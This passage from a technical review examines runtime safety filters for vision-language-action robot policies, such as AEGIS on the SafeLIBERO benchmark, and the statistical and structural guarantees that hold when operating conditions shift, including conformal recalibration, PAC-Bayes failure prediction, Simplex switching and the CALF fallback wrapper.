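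The same mathematics also works with boundaries learned from failures. *ProbeAct* (2026) describes a system that places these boundaries where the robot has already failed. After an initial failure, the system only pushes the arm back and lets the policy try again. It adds a permanent spherical zone around the spot only after that retry, because a permanent zone for every minor error would restrict the robot too much and lower its success rate. The arm must avoid the zone until it starts to grasp the object.

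### Counting collisions and completed tasks

SafeLIBERO, released with a filter called AEGIS in December 2025, adds an obstacle such as a wine bottle, a moka pot or a book to simulated household tasks from LIBERO. It has 16 tasks in four suites: Spatial (different layouts), Goal (different instructions), Object (different target objects) and Long (tasks with several stages). The obstacle is close to the target object in Level I and in the arm's path in Level II. Each task at each level is a separate scenario, and the 32 scenarios are run 50 times each, for a total of 1,600 runs.

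According to *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026), a run counts as a collision if the obstacle moves more than 1 mm. The run then continues, so the robot can knock over the obstacle and still complete the task. SafeLIBERO's success rate includes such runs, so later studies also report a "safe success" rate, which counts only tasks completed without a collision. In Agarwal's tests, the policy $\pi_{0.5}$ without a filter completed 60.00% of runs, but only 15.06% safely.

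Policies that complete more tasks are not necessarily safer. In one *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) comparison on household tasks, completion rates ranged from 43.1% to 81.9%, while safety rates ranged only from 48.9% to 52.0%. The policy that completed the most tasks ranked sixth of nine for safety.

### How AEGIS corrects a motion

AEGIS works in four steps:

1. Before the arm moves, a vision-language model looks at the scene and the instruction and names the obstacle that the arm is most likely to hit.
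2. A detector finds this object in the camera images, and depth readings turn it into a cloud of points in space. AEGIS discards the outermost 20% of the points as likely noise and keeps the largest remaining cluster.
3. It fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses those points. A second ellipsoid encloses the gripper and moves with it.
4. Twenty times a second, it replaces the policy's command with the nearest one that keeps the two ellipsoids apart.

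The last step is an optimization problem:

$$u^* = \underset{u}{\operatorname{argmin}}\;\lVert u - u_{\text{VLA}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\,h(x)$$

Here $u_{\text{VLA}}$ is the policy's command, $u$ is a candidate command, $u^*$ is the command the arm executes, and $x$ is the current state. The gap between the ellipsoids, $h$, is measured from the obstacle's ellipsoid to a plane touching the gripper's ellipsoid. AEGIS turns this plane as the gripper moves. The rate at which $u$ would change the gap is $\dot h$, and $\alpha$ is a constant set to 10.

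A function used this way is called a control barrier function. It is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary, and the constraint limits how quickly it falls. A 5 cm gap may close at no more than 50 cm per second. At 1 cm the limit is 10 cm per second, and at zero the gap may not shrink at all. The gripper can therefore approach the obstacle but not cross the boundary. If the policy's command already meets the constraint, AEGIS leaves it unchanged.

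A theorem guarantees that the gripper will not hit the obstacle under these assumptions:

- The vision-language model identifies the right obstacle.
- The noise filter removes only noise, so the remaining points represent the whole obstacle.
- The two ellipsoids completely enclose the obstacle and the gripper.
- The ellipsoids are apart at the start, and the arm can carry out a command that meets the constraint at every step.

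The theorem covers only the gripper and the one obstacle that the model named. The rest of the arm can still hit things.

### Why completion rose

In AEGIS's original test, the gripper could move in any direction but not rotate. English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, reprint the results. Each cell gives the figure without and with AEGIS:

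| Suite | Collision avoided | Task completed | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 15.25% → 75.50% | 59.75% → 73.25% | 201.65 → 188.20 |
| Goal | 23.75% → 81.50% | 54.25% → 75.25% | 210.31 → 179.60 |
| Object | 23.00% → 74.75% | 53.75% → 80.25% | 223.01 → 201.26 |
| Long | 12.75% → 79.63% | 35.75% → 43.75% | 477.99 → 480.12 |
| Average | 18.69% → 77.85% | 50.88% → 68.13% | 278.24 → 262.30 |

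The filter prevented most collisions, and the robot also completed more tasks in every suite. Collisions in these scenes often spoil the task, because an obstacle that tips over can cover the target object or block the way to it. Completion rose most in the Object suite with the obstacle close to the target, from 36.5% to 84.0%. In one of those scenarios, the policy failed all 50 runs without AEGIS and completed 74% of runs with it. When the obstacle was in the arm's path, completion in the same suite rose only from 71.0% to 76.5%.

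The gain in task completion depends heavily on the test. It was 17 points in the original results, but a 2026 revision of AEGIS reports nearly 10%. When Agarwal reran all 1,600 episodes with a different vision-language model naming the obstacle, completion rose by about 5 points, from 60.00% to 64.88%. In *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026), it rose by 19 points, from 49.1% to 68.1%. That test gave AEGIS the correct name of the obstacle, ran it at 100 commands per second and used slightly different criteria for collisions and completion.

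### Protecting the rest of the arm

Both reruns also included filters that cover more of the robot. Agarwal placed five ellipsoids around the gripper, wrist and forearm, each with its own constraint. Wilkinson and colleagues replaced the ellipsoids with a smooth function computed from a map of occupied space. They solve Poisson's equation over the free space to get this function, which is zero on every obstacle's surface and positive elsewhere. The filter applies the barrier constraint at hundreds of points on the arm and on any object it is holding.

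Subtracting collisions and safe successes from 100% leaves the task failures, so the results fit O'Brien and colleagues' three outcomes:

| Test | Filter | Safe success | Task failure | Harmful failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal | None | 15.1% | 1.5% | 83.4% |
| | AEGIS | 49.8% | 19.5% | 30.8% |
| | Gripper, wrist and forearm | 52.9% | 21.9% | 25.2% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | None | 18.3% | 4.8% | 76.9% |
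| | AEGIS | 54.4% | 18.6% | 27.0% |
| | Whole arm and held object | 52.1% | 39.1% | 8.8% |

AEGIS turned roughly two-thirds of the harmful failures it removed into safe successes and the rest into task failures. The whole-arm filter cut the remaining harm by two-thirds, but almost all the runs it made safe became task failures.

The whole-arm filter completed 55.5% of tasks and AEGIS completed 68.1%, but about 10 points of that 12.6-point gap come from tasks that AEGIS completed with a collision. Their safe success rates differ by only 2.3 points, which is within the margin of error. That average combines suites with opposite results. In the Long suite, safe success was 50.2% with the whole-arm filter and 26.0% with AEGIS. In the Goal suite, it was 53.2% with the whole-arm filter and 76.8% with AEGIS.

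Protecting the held object accounted for much of the benefit. Without it, the whole-arm filter avoided collisions in 76.7% of runs instead of 91.2%, and safe success was 38.0% instead of 52.1%.

The collisions that remain are probably milder too. In Agarwal's test, unfiltered runs typically pushed the obstacle 147.7 mm, while collisions that got past the five-ellipsoid filter typically pushed it 32.5 mm. On a small real arm, a version of this filter that tracks moving obstacles reduced the runs in which the arm touched the hazard from 11 of 16 to 3 of 16. The arm completed 11 placements with the filter and 13 without it, but there were too few runs to tell whether the filter reduced task success.

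These filters also differ in what they do when no command satisfies the constraints. Agarwal's filter lets the policy's original command through, which risks a collision. A filter could instead stop the arm, but then the task would fail.

### Losing the path after a correction

A vision-language-action model learns from demonstrations, so it performs best in positions like those in the demonstrations. A filter can push the arm higher or farther to the side than any demonstrator went. The arm avoids the obstacle, but the policy may then behave erratically and never return to the task. AEGIS's developers observed this in their own tests. Wilkinson and colleagues saw arms pushed off course try to pick up an object that the filter would not let them touch. Other arms were already holding an object and needed to take a long detour, but the policy kept choosing an unsafe short-term goal.

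This is a distribution shift caused by the safety function. In *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026), Huang, Chang and colleagues address it through the training data. They keep the number of demonstrations the same but have some of them complete the task along different paths, curving or passing to the left or right. If $p_0$ is the distribution of states in the ordinary demonstrations and $p_\nu$ the distribution in the varied ones, the combined data have the distribution

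$$p_{\text{new}} = (1-\beta)\,p_0 + \beta\,p_\nu$$

where $\beta$ is the share of varied demonstrations. The researchers prove that if $p_\nu$ is closer than $p_0$ to the states the robot meets with the filter on, then $p_{\text{new}}$ is closer as well. Developers cannot check this condition when they collect the data, because those states depend on the policy, the filter and the scene. On a real arm with obstacles in its way, safe success rose to as much as 90%, from 0% for the ordinary policies. The method requires training the policy again, so it isn't an option for a policy that must stay fixed.

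*Route-Guided Repair* leaves the policy alone and gives the filter a way around the obstacle. Park, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models*, use the fact that the policy plans several actions at a time. Adding up the planned movements gives a predicted path. If it enters the obstacle's ellipsoid, the method draws one route to the left and one to the right, each with a point to enter the detour, a point to leave it and a point to rejoin the original path. It scores both routes for clearance, progress, length and distance from the policy's plan, and adds the better one to AEGIS's optimization problem:

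$$u^* = \underset{u}{\operatorname{argmin}}\;\lVert u - u_{\text{VLA}} \rVert_W^2 + \beta_t\,\lambda_r\,\lVert u^{xyz} - u_{\text{route}} \rVert^2$$

$W$ weights the parts of the command, $u^{xyz}$ is the part that moves the gripper without rotating it, $u_{\text{route}}$ points to the next point on the route, and $\lambda_r$ sets how strongly the route counts. $\beta_t$ is 1 while the robot is on a detour and 0 otherwise. The safety constraint stays the same, so the route can influence only the choice among safe commands.

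| Average over four suites | AEGIS | Route-Guided Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Collision avoided | 64.69% | 69.06% |
| Task completed | 62.81% | 65.00% |
| Safe success | 47.19% | 49.69% |
| Average steps | 109.87 | 118.45 |

These gains are small for the size of the test. With 10 runs per scenario, each suite had 80 runs, so the gain in safe success is 8 runs in 320. If the runs were independent, two equally good filters would differ by at least that much in about half of such tests.

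The net gain in safe successes came from the Object suite, which had 11 more. Spatial and Long had one more each, and Goal had five fewer. Goal got worse on every measure, with completion falling from 85.00% to 80.00%. Object's improvement in collision avoidance, from 45 to 61 of 80 runs, is harder to attribute to chance. Detours may therefore help in some layouts and hinder the task in others.

The researchers also removed the rejoin point and the route scoring, one at a time. Each removal lowered safe success by less than 2 points, too little to show that either part matters.

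### Correcting the plan while it forms

AEGIS checks only the next command, so it intervenes when the gripper is already close to the obstacle. English and colleagues correct the whole plan earlier. The policy $\pi_{0.5}$ produces a plan of ten actions by starting with random numbers and refining them, typically in ten rounds. In each round, their method predicts where the unfinished plan would take the gripper and requires

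$$B_j \ge (1-\gamma)\,B_{j-1}, \qquad j = 1,\dots,10$$

Here $B_j$ is the gap to the obstacle after action $j$, minus a margin of 1 cm, and $\gamma$ is 0.9, so each action may use at most 90% of the remaining gap. If the plan breaks this rule, the method makes the smallest change that makes the plan comply and passes the corrected plan to the next round. The policy can then adapt the rest of the plan to the correction.

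The robot avoided collisions in 82.81% of runs and completed the task in 81.62%, compared with 77.85% and 68.13% in AEGIS's original results. Completion in the Long suite rose from 43.75% to 76.75%, which would fit the idea that repeated last-moment corrections push the policy off its path.

However, English and colleagues took obstacle positions from the simulator, while AEGIS estimated them from images. That advantage alone could explain the 5-point difference in avoidance. In Agarwal's tests, giving a gripper-only filter exact geometry reduced the collision rate from 31.31% to 21.94%.

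The time limits also seem to differ. The new method averaged 484 steps on one scenario in the Object suite. AEGIS's runs in that suite apparently ended at 300 steps, since a scenario that the unfiltered policy never completed has an average of exactly 300.00. Because more time gives a robot more chances to finish, the comparison can't show how much of the gain in completion comes from correcting the plan early.

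English and colleagues don't report safe success, but their two rates imply that it is between 64.4% and 81.6%. Even the lower figure is above the 47% to 54% that AEGIS achieved in the three later tests, though AEGIS did not have the same advantages in those tests. AEGIS's collision avoidance ranged from 64.69% to 77.85% across the four tests, so a lead of a few points over a figure copied from another study is weak evidence.

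### Obstacles that move

AEGIS locates the obstacle once, before the run, so if the obstacle then moves, the filter keeps the arm away from its old position. Calling a large vision-language model at every step would be too slow, so Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, take the information from the policy itself. They found that a single attention head in $\pi_{0.5}$ reliably responds to the object the arm is heading for. Their filter, KNOWS, treats every other object as an obstacle and updates the obstacles' positions at each step. When the attention head's signal is unclear, KNOWS treats the target as an obstacle too.

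The researchers added a third level to SafeLIBERO, in which an obstacle moves for 1.5 seconds and then stops. They compared KNOWS with a stand-in for AEGIS that received the obstacle's true position at the start and never updated it. Averaging their results over the four suites gives:

| Filter | Collisions, static | Safe success, static | Collisions, moving | Safe success, moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
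| None | 82.3% | 15.8% | 76.3% | 21.4% |
| Position fixed at start | 20.8% | 59.4% | 70.8% | 25.5% |
| KNOWS | 27.4% | 56.8% | 26.9% | 55.8% |

With a moving obstacle, the fixed filter was little better than no filter, while KNOWS worked about as well as it did in static scenes. In static scenes, KNOWS had somewhat more collisions than the fixed filter, which had the advantage of knowing the obstacle's true position. Task completion in the static Long scenes fell from 52.8% without a filter to 42.0% with KNOWS.

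Unlike AEGIS, the stand-in uses the true position, so we can't use these figures to rank KNOWS against AEGIS's published results. KNOWS uses a relaxed form of the barrier condition, which the researchers describe as a practical safety margin rather than a formal certificate.

Agarwal's filter tracks the obstacle's movement in the camera image instead. Across six conditions, five with a moving hazard, it reduced the collision rate from 65.62% to 27.27% and raised the safe success rate from 29.35% to 50.43%. The rates for KNOWS are similar, but the two studies used different obstacle movements, scenes and collision criteria.

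### Training on corrections that were never executed

A filter leaves the policy unchanged, so the policy can keep proposing the same unsafe motion and the filter can keep rejecting it until time runs out. Cui, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Runtime Feedback Through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models*, found severe cases of this on another benchmark, VLA-Arena. In a task that required picking up an onion from among bottles, adding AEGIS cut $\pi_{0.5}$'s success rate from 81.3% to 1.3%. The policy caused almost no unwanted contact without the filter, so AEGIS had little harm to prevent.

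FailBank uses a similar filter as a teacher. The policy controls the arm in simulation while the teacher records the correction it would have made at each step, without executing it. FailBank then checks how each run developed and keeps the corrections that look useful, giving more weight to those followed by safe progress. It also keeps uncorrected actions from successful runs so that training doesn't degrade behavior that already works. It trains a small add-on to the policy's weights on both the corrections and the uncorrected actions, and accepts the result only if the policy's actions have not changed too much on held-out data.

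The researchers did not execute the filter's corrections while collecting data because the corrections caused more failures than they prevented. In 46 paired runs, the policy succeeded 40 times by itself and 37 times with the corrections. The corrections prevented five failures but caused eight of the nine that occurred in the corrected runs. Training on those failures would have taught the policy little about its own mistakes.

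All the data came from one task, picking up a mango at the easier of two levels. The researchers then tested the policy on ten tasks, five at each level, and repeated the procedure with the older policy $\pi_0$. Cost is VLA-Arena's total for unwanted contact over a run, excluding any cost present at the start.

| | Completed, $\pi_{0.5}$ | Cost, $\pi_{0.5}$ | Completed, $\pi_0$ | Cost, $\pi_0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
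| Original policy | 66.0% | 47.8 | 47.5% | 10.6 |
| With AEGIS | 49.1% | 29.0 | 44.9% | 6.3 |
| After FailBank | 74.5% | 30.8 | 54.4% | 8.1 |

AEGIS raised completion on SafeLIBERO but lowered it by 17 points here. In the onion task, the target was one of the objects AEGIS had to protect, so AEGIS steered the robot away from it. FailBank raised completion with both policies and achieved most of AEGIS's reduction in contact cost. The figures don't include safe success, and total contact cost can fall because a few very bad runs improve, so they don't show how many runs became collision-free.

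Over five rounds of training on the easier onion task, completion peaked after the second round and cost was lowest after the third, though both stayed better than the original policy's.

The teacher uses exact positions from the simulator, but the trained policy needs only camera images and the arm's own position readings. The policy runs without a filter, so no safety function corrects any unsafe motion it proposes.

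## What can be guaranteed when operating conditions change

Most of the harm rates in the cases so far come from tests under conditions that the developers chose. A robot in use will meet other conditions, and how much of a guarantee still applies then depends on what it is based on. A statistical guarantee comes from a sample of test runs and covers new runs under the same conditions. A structural guarantee is based on a model of the machine or on a fallback controller that engineers already trust. It covers every situation in which the model is right and the fallback works, however often each situation occurs.

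In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) consider it infeasible to guarantee that learned components will never fail in an open environment. They aim instead for a statistical guarantee that, with confidence $1-\delta$, the error rate is at most $\epsilon$.

### Bounds from a count of failures

Suppose each run has the same probability $p$ of ending in harm, independently of the others. The probability of seeing no harm in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

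$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a system completes n independent runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. TAIL-Safe's 50 perfect runs on a real arm are therefore consistent with a failure rate as high as about 6%, and its 200 perfect simulated runs are consistent with a rate as high as 1.5%. Showing that harm occurs in fewer than 0.1% of runs would take about 3,000 runs without a harmful failure.

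If some runs end in harm, the count gives a confidence interval for the true rate of harm. The robot arm with the clipped goal had 7 collisions in 100,000 runs, and the 95% interval for its true collision rate is roughly 0.003% to 0.014%. The interval's width relative to the rate depends mainly on the number of failures, so a safety function's failure rate becomes harder to measure precisely as the function improves. O'Brien and colleagues give no intervals and leave them to future work.

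The runs also have to be independent. Fifty runs with the same object in nearly the same place are worth fewer than fifty.

### When the shift is known

Developers sometimes know how operating conditions will differ from testing conditions. Let $h(x)$ be the probability of harm in situation $x$, and let $p_T(x)$ and $p_O(x)$ be the probabilities of meeting that situation in testing and in operation. Their ratio, $w(x) = p_O(x)/p_T(x)$, is the likelihood ratio. The harm rate in operation is then

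$$U^H_O = \sum_x p_O(x)\,h(x) = \sum_x w(x)\,p_T(x)\,h(x) \;\le\; w_{\max}\,U^H_T$$

where $U^H_T$ is the harm rate in testing. If no situation becomes more than $w_{\max}$ times as likely, harm rises at most $w_{\max}$-fold. Developers don't need to know where the failures are to use this bound.

O'Brien and colleagues did not test the clipped arm with goals drawn only from 30 to 50 inches, but the bound covers that case. Restricting the range makes those goals 2.5 times as likely, so the estimated collision rate is at most 2.5 × 0.007% = 0.0175%. Replacing 0.007% with the upper end of its interval raises that limit to about 0.036%.

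The bound gives no limit when the obstacle's speed follows a normal distribution with mean 3 and standard deviation 2, with negative values set to zero. About 6.7% of the runs then have a speed of exactly zero. Uniform sampling between 0 and 10 practically never produces that speed, so $w$ is infinite there.

Developers can still get a limit by treating the untested cases separately. With goals from 30 to 50 inches, any situation with a moving obstacle becomes at most about 5 times as likely, so these situations contribute at most 0.035% to the total. A further 0.02% of speeds would exceed 10 and be set to exactly 10, which the tests also practically never produced. If every run at either of these exact speeds might end in harm, the total limit is about 6.7%, nearly 400 times the 0.0175% for uniform speeds.

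Judging by how the arm works, an obstacle that never moves is probably harmless, but the test counts don't show this. If 300 extra runs with a stationary obstacle produced no collisions, the bound on harm in that case would be 1%, and its contribution to the total would fall from 6.7% to about 0.07%.

O'Brien and colleagues' prediction formula makes this problem hard to see because it uses tests with slow obstacles to represent a stationary obstacle in the same box. Each box has only about 100 tests, so a box with no collisions could still have a harm rate of 3%.

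Bensalem and colleagues propose a monitor that also uses boxes, grouping a network's past internal signals into boxes of good and bad behavior. It uses the past cases in each box to bound the error there. They leave to future work how to combine these separate bounds into a guarantee for the whole component.

### Recalibrating a trigger

A known shift also allows developers to correct a trigger's threshold. In basic conformal prediction, which Chakraborty and colleagues used for the taxiing aircraft, the threshold comes from ranking the scores of held-out failures. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) introduced a weighted version, in which each score counts in proportion to its likelihood ratio:

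$$p_i = \frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(x_j) + w(x_{n+1})}$$

Here $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the held-out cases and $x_{n+1}$ is the new one. The threshold is the lowest score at which the cumulative weight reaches $1-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the permitted miss rate. If all the ratios are equal, this is the basic method.

Suppose developers have 99 failure images, 66 from the day and 33 from the night, and allow 10% of failures to go undetected. Each image gets a score, and a high score means the detector nearly missed the failure. Night failures are harder to detect, so all 33 night images score higher than the day images. The basic method sets the threshold at the 90th-lowest score, so the detector catches every failure by day and about 71% at night. If two-thirds of failures in operation occur at night, the detector will miss about 20% of all failures, twice the permitted rate.

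Weighting makes each day image count half as much and each night image count twice as much. This moves the threshold to the 95th score and returns the miss rate to about 10%. The trigger fires more readily, so it will raise more false alarms. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) notes that a shift toward easier cases has the opposite effect on the threshold.

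Weighting makes the data less informative. A common estimate of the effective sample size is $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$, which gives 66 in this example instead of 99. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) warns that the achieved rate therefore varies more from one set of calibration data to another. The loss can be severe for methods that rely on the largest ratio. In an example from *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026), a small group of cases becomes 21 times as likely, while the likelihood of other cases hardly changes. The group makes up only about 1% of cases in operation, but a bound scaled by the largest ratio is as loose as one computed with 1/21 of the calibration data.

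The weighted guarantee also has conditions. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) requires that the likelihood ratio is known and that the link between situation and outcome stays the same, so that a given image is as likely to precede a failure as it was in calibration. *KMM-CP* (2026) adds that every kind of situation met in operation must have had a nonzero probability in calibration. The stationary obstacle broke this same requirement.

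The method fails when the shift is unknown. Developers can estimate the ratio from unlabeled images of a new place, but those images don't show whether the link between situation and outcome has changed. Two runways might look identical to the camera even though one is slippery and an aircraft would run off it from positions that are safe on the other. Weighting also can't account for a hazard missing from the calibration data, such as the yellow lines that caused errors in both TaxiNet and its detector, because there is no image to give more weight to.

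### Shift caused by the safety function

A safety function changes operating conditions by acting. Once it has corrected a motion or slowed a vehicle, the machine is in a state that the unprotected policy might never have reached, so error rates measured without the function may no longer hold.

Some of them do carry over. Until the first alarm, a run is the same with and without the function, provided that the trigger only observes. The harm rate with the function on is therefore

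$$H = m + q\,f$$

where $m$ is the probability that a run ends in harm without any alarm, $q$ is the probability of at least one alarm, and $f$ is the share of runs with an alarm that still end in harm. Developers can measure $m$ and $q$ by letting the trigger watch the unprotected policy, but measuring $f$ requires tests with the intervention switched on.

In the opening example of a thousand runs, $m$ was 0.1% and $q$ was 8.5%. If every intervention works, harm falls from 5% to 0.1%. If every intervention ends in harm, harm rises to 8.6%, which is worse than having no safety function.

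An intervention that ends the run, such as a stop, makes $f$ fairly easy to measure. If the function returns control to the policy, the policy has to continue from unfamiliar states, as it did after AEGIS pushed arms off course, and the trigger's later error rates are also unknown. The clip on the robot arm's goal acts from the first second of a run, so measurements made without the clip don't apply to the runs it affects.

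Interventions also distort the data from which a trigger learns. Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, trained a trigger for a simulated six-rotor drone that had to stay inside a permitted volume of airspace. The fallback turned off the rotors and opened a parachute, which ended the flight. Reinforcement learning normally tries actions at random, but a flight has hundreds or thousands of steps. If the trigger opened the parachute at random in only 0.5% of steps, fewer than 1% of 1,000-step flights would finish, and the trigger could hardly learn what a successful mission looks like. The researchers therefore began training with flights in which a simple rule opened the parachute whenever the drone came within a set distance of the boundary.

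The learned switch used a weighted sum of the drone's velocity, its distance from the boundary and the wind, so that engineers could check it. In simulated winds that pushed the unprotected drone out of bounds in about a quarter of flights, the switch balanced unnecessary parachute deployments against boundary violations better than the distance rule did. This is a statistical result for those winds.

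### A failure predictor for new environments

Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, bound how often a trigger will be wrong in environments the robot has never seen. An environment might be a field of obstacles for a drone or a set of mugs on a table. The trigger is a network that predicts from recent camera images whether the robot's fixed policy will fail. As with Sinha and colleagues' monitor, the guarantee covers whole runs. A run counts as an error if the trigger raises an alarm but the run succeeds, or if the run fails without an earlier alarm.

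The method, called PAC-Bayes, trains a probability distribution over predictors instead of a single one. With confidence $1-\delta$,

$$e \;\le\; \hat e + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0) + \ln(2\sqrt{N}/\delta)}{2N}}$$

Here $e$ is the average error rate in new environments, $\hat e$ is the rate in the $N$ training environments, $P$ is the trained distribution, and $P_0$ is a starting distribution fixed before training. The KL term measures how far training moved $P$ from $P_0$, so a predictor that adapted heavily to its training environments gets a looser bound. Training minimizes the whole right-hand side of the bound.

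For the drone, the researchers used 10,000 simulated environments to choose $P_0$ and another 10,000 to compute the bound. For the arm, they used 5,000 for each purpose.

| Task | Policy's failure rate in simulation | Bound on predictor's errors | Errors on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, randomly placed obstacles | 25.3% | 12.8% | 1 of 15 (6.7%) |
| Drone, obstacles hidden behind others | 51.4% | 15.4% | 2 of 15 (13.3%) |
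| Arm grasping mugs, best policy | 12.4% | 8.7% | 2 of 30 (6.7%) |
| Arm grasping mugs, middle policy | 22.3% | 13.0% | 4 of 30 (13.3%) |
| Arm grasping mugs, weakest policy | 48.5% | 14.2% | 4 of 30 (13.3%) |

In new simulated environments, the drone's error rates were just under 3 points below their bounds, so the bounds are fairly tight. On the real arm, the middle policy slightly exceeded its bound. Chance could easily explain this with 30 trials, though the researchers also mention differences between real and simulated camera images.

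When the predictor stopped the real drone, the researchers repeated the trial with the predictor turned off to check whether the alarm was correct. The predictor caught all 11 failures in the two drone settings. By the same calculation as for clean runs, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 24%.

A predictor can satisfy a bound on total errors and still miss every failure. In an example from Farid and colleagues, 87.5% of runs succeed, and the predictor with the fewest errors never raises an alarm, so it is wrong in only the 12.5% of runs that fail. They therefore also derive separate bounds for missed failures and false alarms, and developers can choose during training how much weight to give each.

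Rare failures remain a problem for this bound. With 10,000 environments and 95% confidence, its square-root term is at least 2 percentage points, even if training doesn't change $P$. For a policy that fails in 0.1% of runs, a predictor that never raised an alarm would be wrong only 0.1% of the time, so a 2% bound on total errors would be useless. The researchers acknowledge this limitation for policies that succeed in 99.9% of runs.

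The guarantee also assumes that new environments come from the same distribution as the training ones, so the robot can face an obstacle field it hasn't seen, but only of a kind it has trained on. The drone's hardware test stayed close to this assumption. The researchers computed its depth images from the measured positions of the drone and the obstacles instead of using a camera, and the simulated flights used paths recorded from the real drone. Farid and colleagues leave environments from a different distribution to future work.

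### Trusted controllers and shields

A structural guarantee does not depend on how likely each situation is. In the Simplex architecture, a monitor switches from an unverified controller to a certified backup before the system becomes unsafe. A shield checks each action and rejects or replaces any that would break a formally stated rule.

The guarantee for a switch is proved by induction. Let $S$ be a set of states such that, from any state in $S$, the backup can always keep the machine in $S$. The monitor lets the learned policy act only if every possible next state lies in $S$, and otherwise the backup acts. If the machine starts in $S$, it is still in $S$ after one step whichever controller acted, and the same argument applies to every later step. The proof doesn't depend on how the policy was trained or how often a situation arises, so more night driving or more distant goals can't invalidate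 it.

A guarantee that covers "every possible next state" depends on a model of how the machine moves and a limit on disturbances such as wind. If a wet floor doubles the braking distance, the monitor may approve an action after which the backup cannot stop the machine in time. The guarantee in the AEGIS theorem also fails if the vision-language model names the wrong obstacle. The system built by Lazarus and colleagues has a simple fallback, but it has no such proof because its switch is learned.

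### A fallback that guarantees arrival

*A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) describes CALF-Wrapper, which combines a fixed learned policy with a slower fallback controller to guarantee that a machine reaches its goal. The fallback controller is known to reach the goal from any state and stay there. The wrapper also uses the policy's critic, a network trained alongside the policy to estimate future reward.

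The wrapper stores a reference value, which is initially the critic's value for the starting state. At each step outside the goal region, the learned policy acts if

$$\hat v(s_t) \ge v^{\dagger}_t + \nu$$

where $\hat v(s_t)$ is the critic's value for the current state, $v^{\dagger}_t$ is the stored value and $\nu$ is a fixed minimum improvement. The current value then replaces the stored one. If the condition fails, the learned policy can still act with a probability that shrinks toward zero over time. Developers choose its starting value, which can be as high as 1. Otherwise the fallback acts.

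The proof requires an upper limit on the critic's output, which developers can impose by clipping it. The stored value rises by at least $\nu$ each time the condition holds, so the limit means the condition can hold only a finite number of times. The random exceptions also stop eventually, because their probabilities add up to a finite number. After that, only the fallback acts, and it reaches the goal. The critic doesn't have to be accurate, and in the most cautious setting, every run reached the goal even when the researchers added noise with a standard deviation of 200 times $\nu$.

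The wrapper was tested in four simulations: a pendulum, a cart that swings up a pole, an underwater vehicle that should avoid a contaminated zone, and a robot that can collect a moving treasure on the way to its goal. The table gives results with well-trained policies, in 100 runs each. Return is the total reward, so higher is better. Outside the goal region, the random exceptions alone would give the learned policy control of at least 10% of the steps in the cautious setting and at least 70% in the trusting setting.

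| Environment | Return, fallback alone | Return, cautious wrapper | Goal reached, cautious | Goal reached, trusting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −373 | −203 | 100% | 92% |
| Cart and pole | −763 | −481 | 100% | 100% |
| Underwater vehicle | −660 | −498 | 100% | 100% |
| Treasure robot | −30 | 33 | 100% | 6% |

The learned pendulum policy alone reached the goal in 77% of runs, with a return of −341, so the cautious wrapper was better than either controller alone. With poorly trained policies, the wrapper still reached the goal in every run, but the return could drop sharply. For the underwater vehicle, it fell to −1,889, far below the fallback's.

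The theorem guarantees only that the machine will eventually reach the goal, so the treasure robot's 6% does not contradict it. A run ends after a fixed number of steps, and in the trusting setting the fallback takes over too late. The critic condition doesn't ensure an early takeover either. For the pendulum, $\nu$ was about 0.0155 and the critic's upper limit was zero. If the stored value started at −100, the condition could hold more than 6,000 times, but a run has only 200 steps. Malaniya and colleagues derive separate probability bounds on arrival time under stronger assumptions.

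The guarantee covers only task completion. The wrapper neither detects nor prevents collisions or other violations of limits, and the researchers warn against reading its goal-reaching rates as safety rates. A vehicle that drives through a forbidden area still satisfies the theorem if it then reaches its goal. A system that must both complete its task and avoid harm would need to combine the wrapper with a shield or use a fallback that also avoids harm. The researchers leave a method that guarantees both to future work.

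### From simulator to robot

Most of the safety functions in these cases were built or tested in simulation, so moving to a real robot already changes the operating conditions. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey, warns that differences in sensor noise, contact physics or motor limits can invalidate a safety claim even when the policy still completes its task. Several methods from 2026 aim to keep guarantees valid when moving from simulation to a real robot.

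*Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) pairs a policy with a region of starting states in which it passed statistical tests. The method samples starting states and disturbances from a candidate region, runs the policy, and feeds any violations back into training. If the policy completes the required number of runs without a violation, the region passes, and the method enlarges it and repeats the process. To show with 95% confidence that the violation rate is at most 1%, the 3/n rule requires about 300 runs without a violation.

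The regions verified this way were 6 times as large as those certified by mathematical proof for a cart balancing a pole, and 224 times as large for a drone. A developer who insisted on the proof would therefore have to rule out much of the drone's usable range. However, the certificate covers only the sampled scenarios in the simulator and runs of limited length. The policies also outperformed the alternatives on real hardware, which is encouraging, but the guarantee does not extend to hardware.

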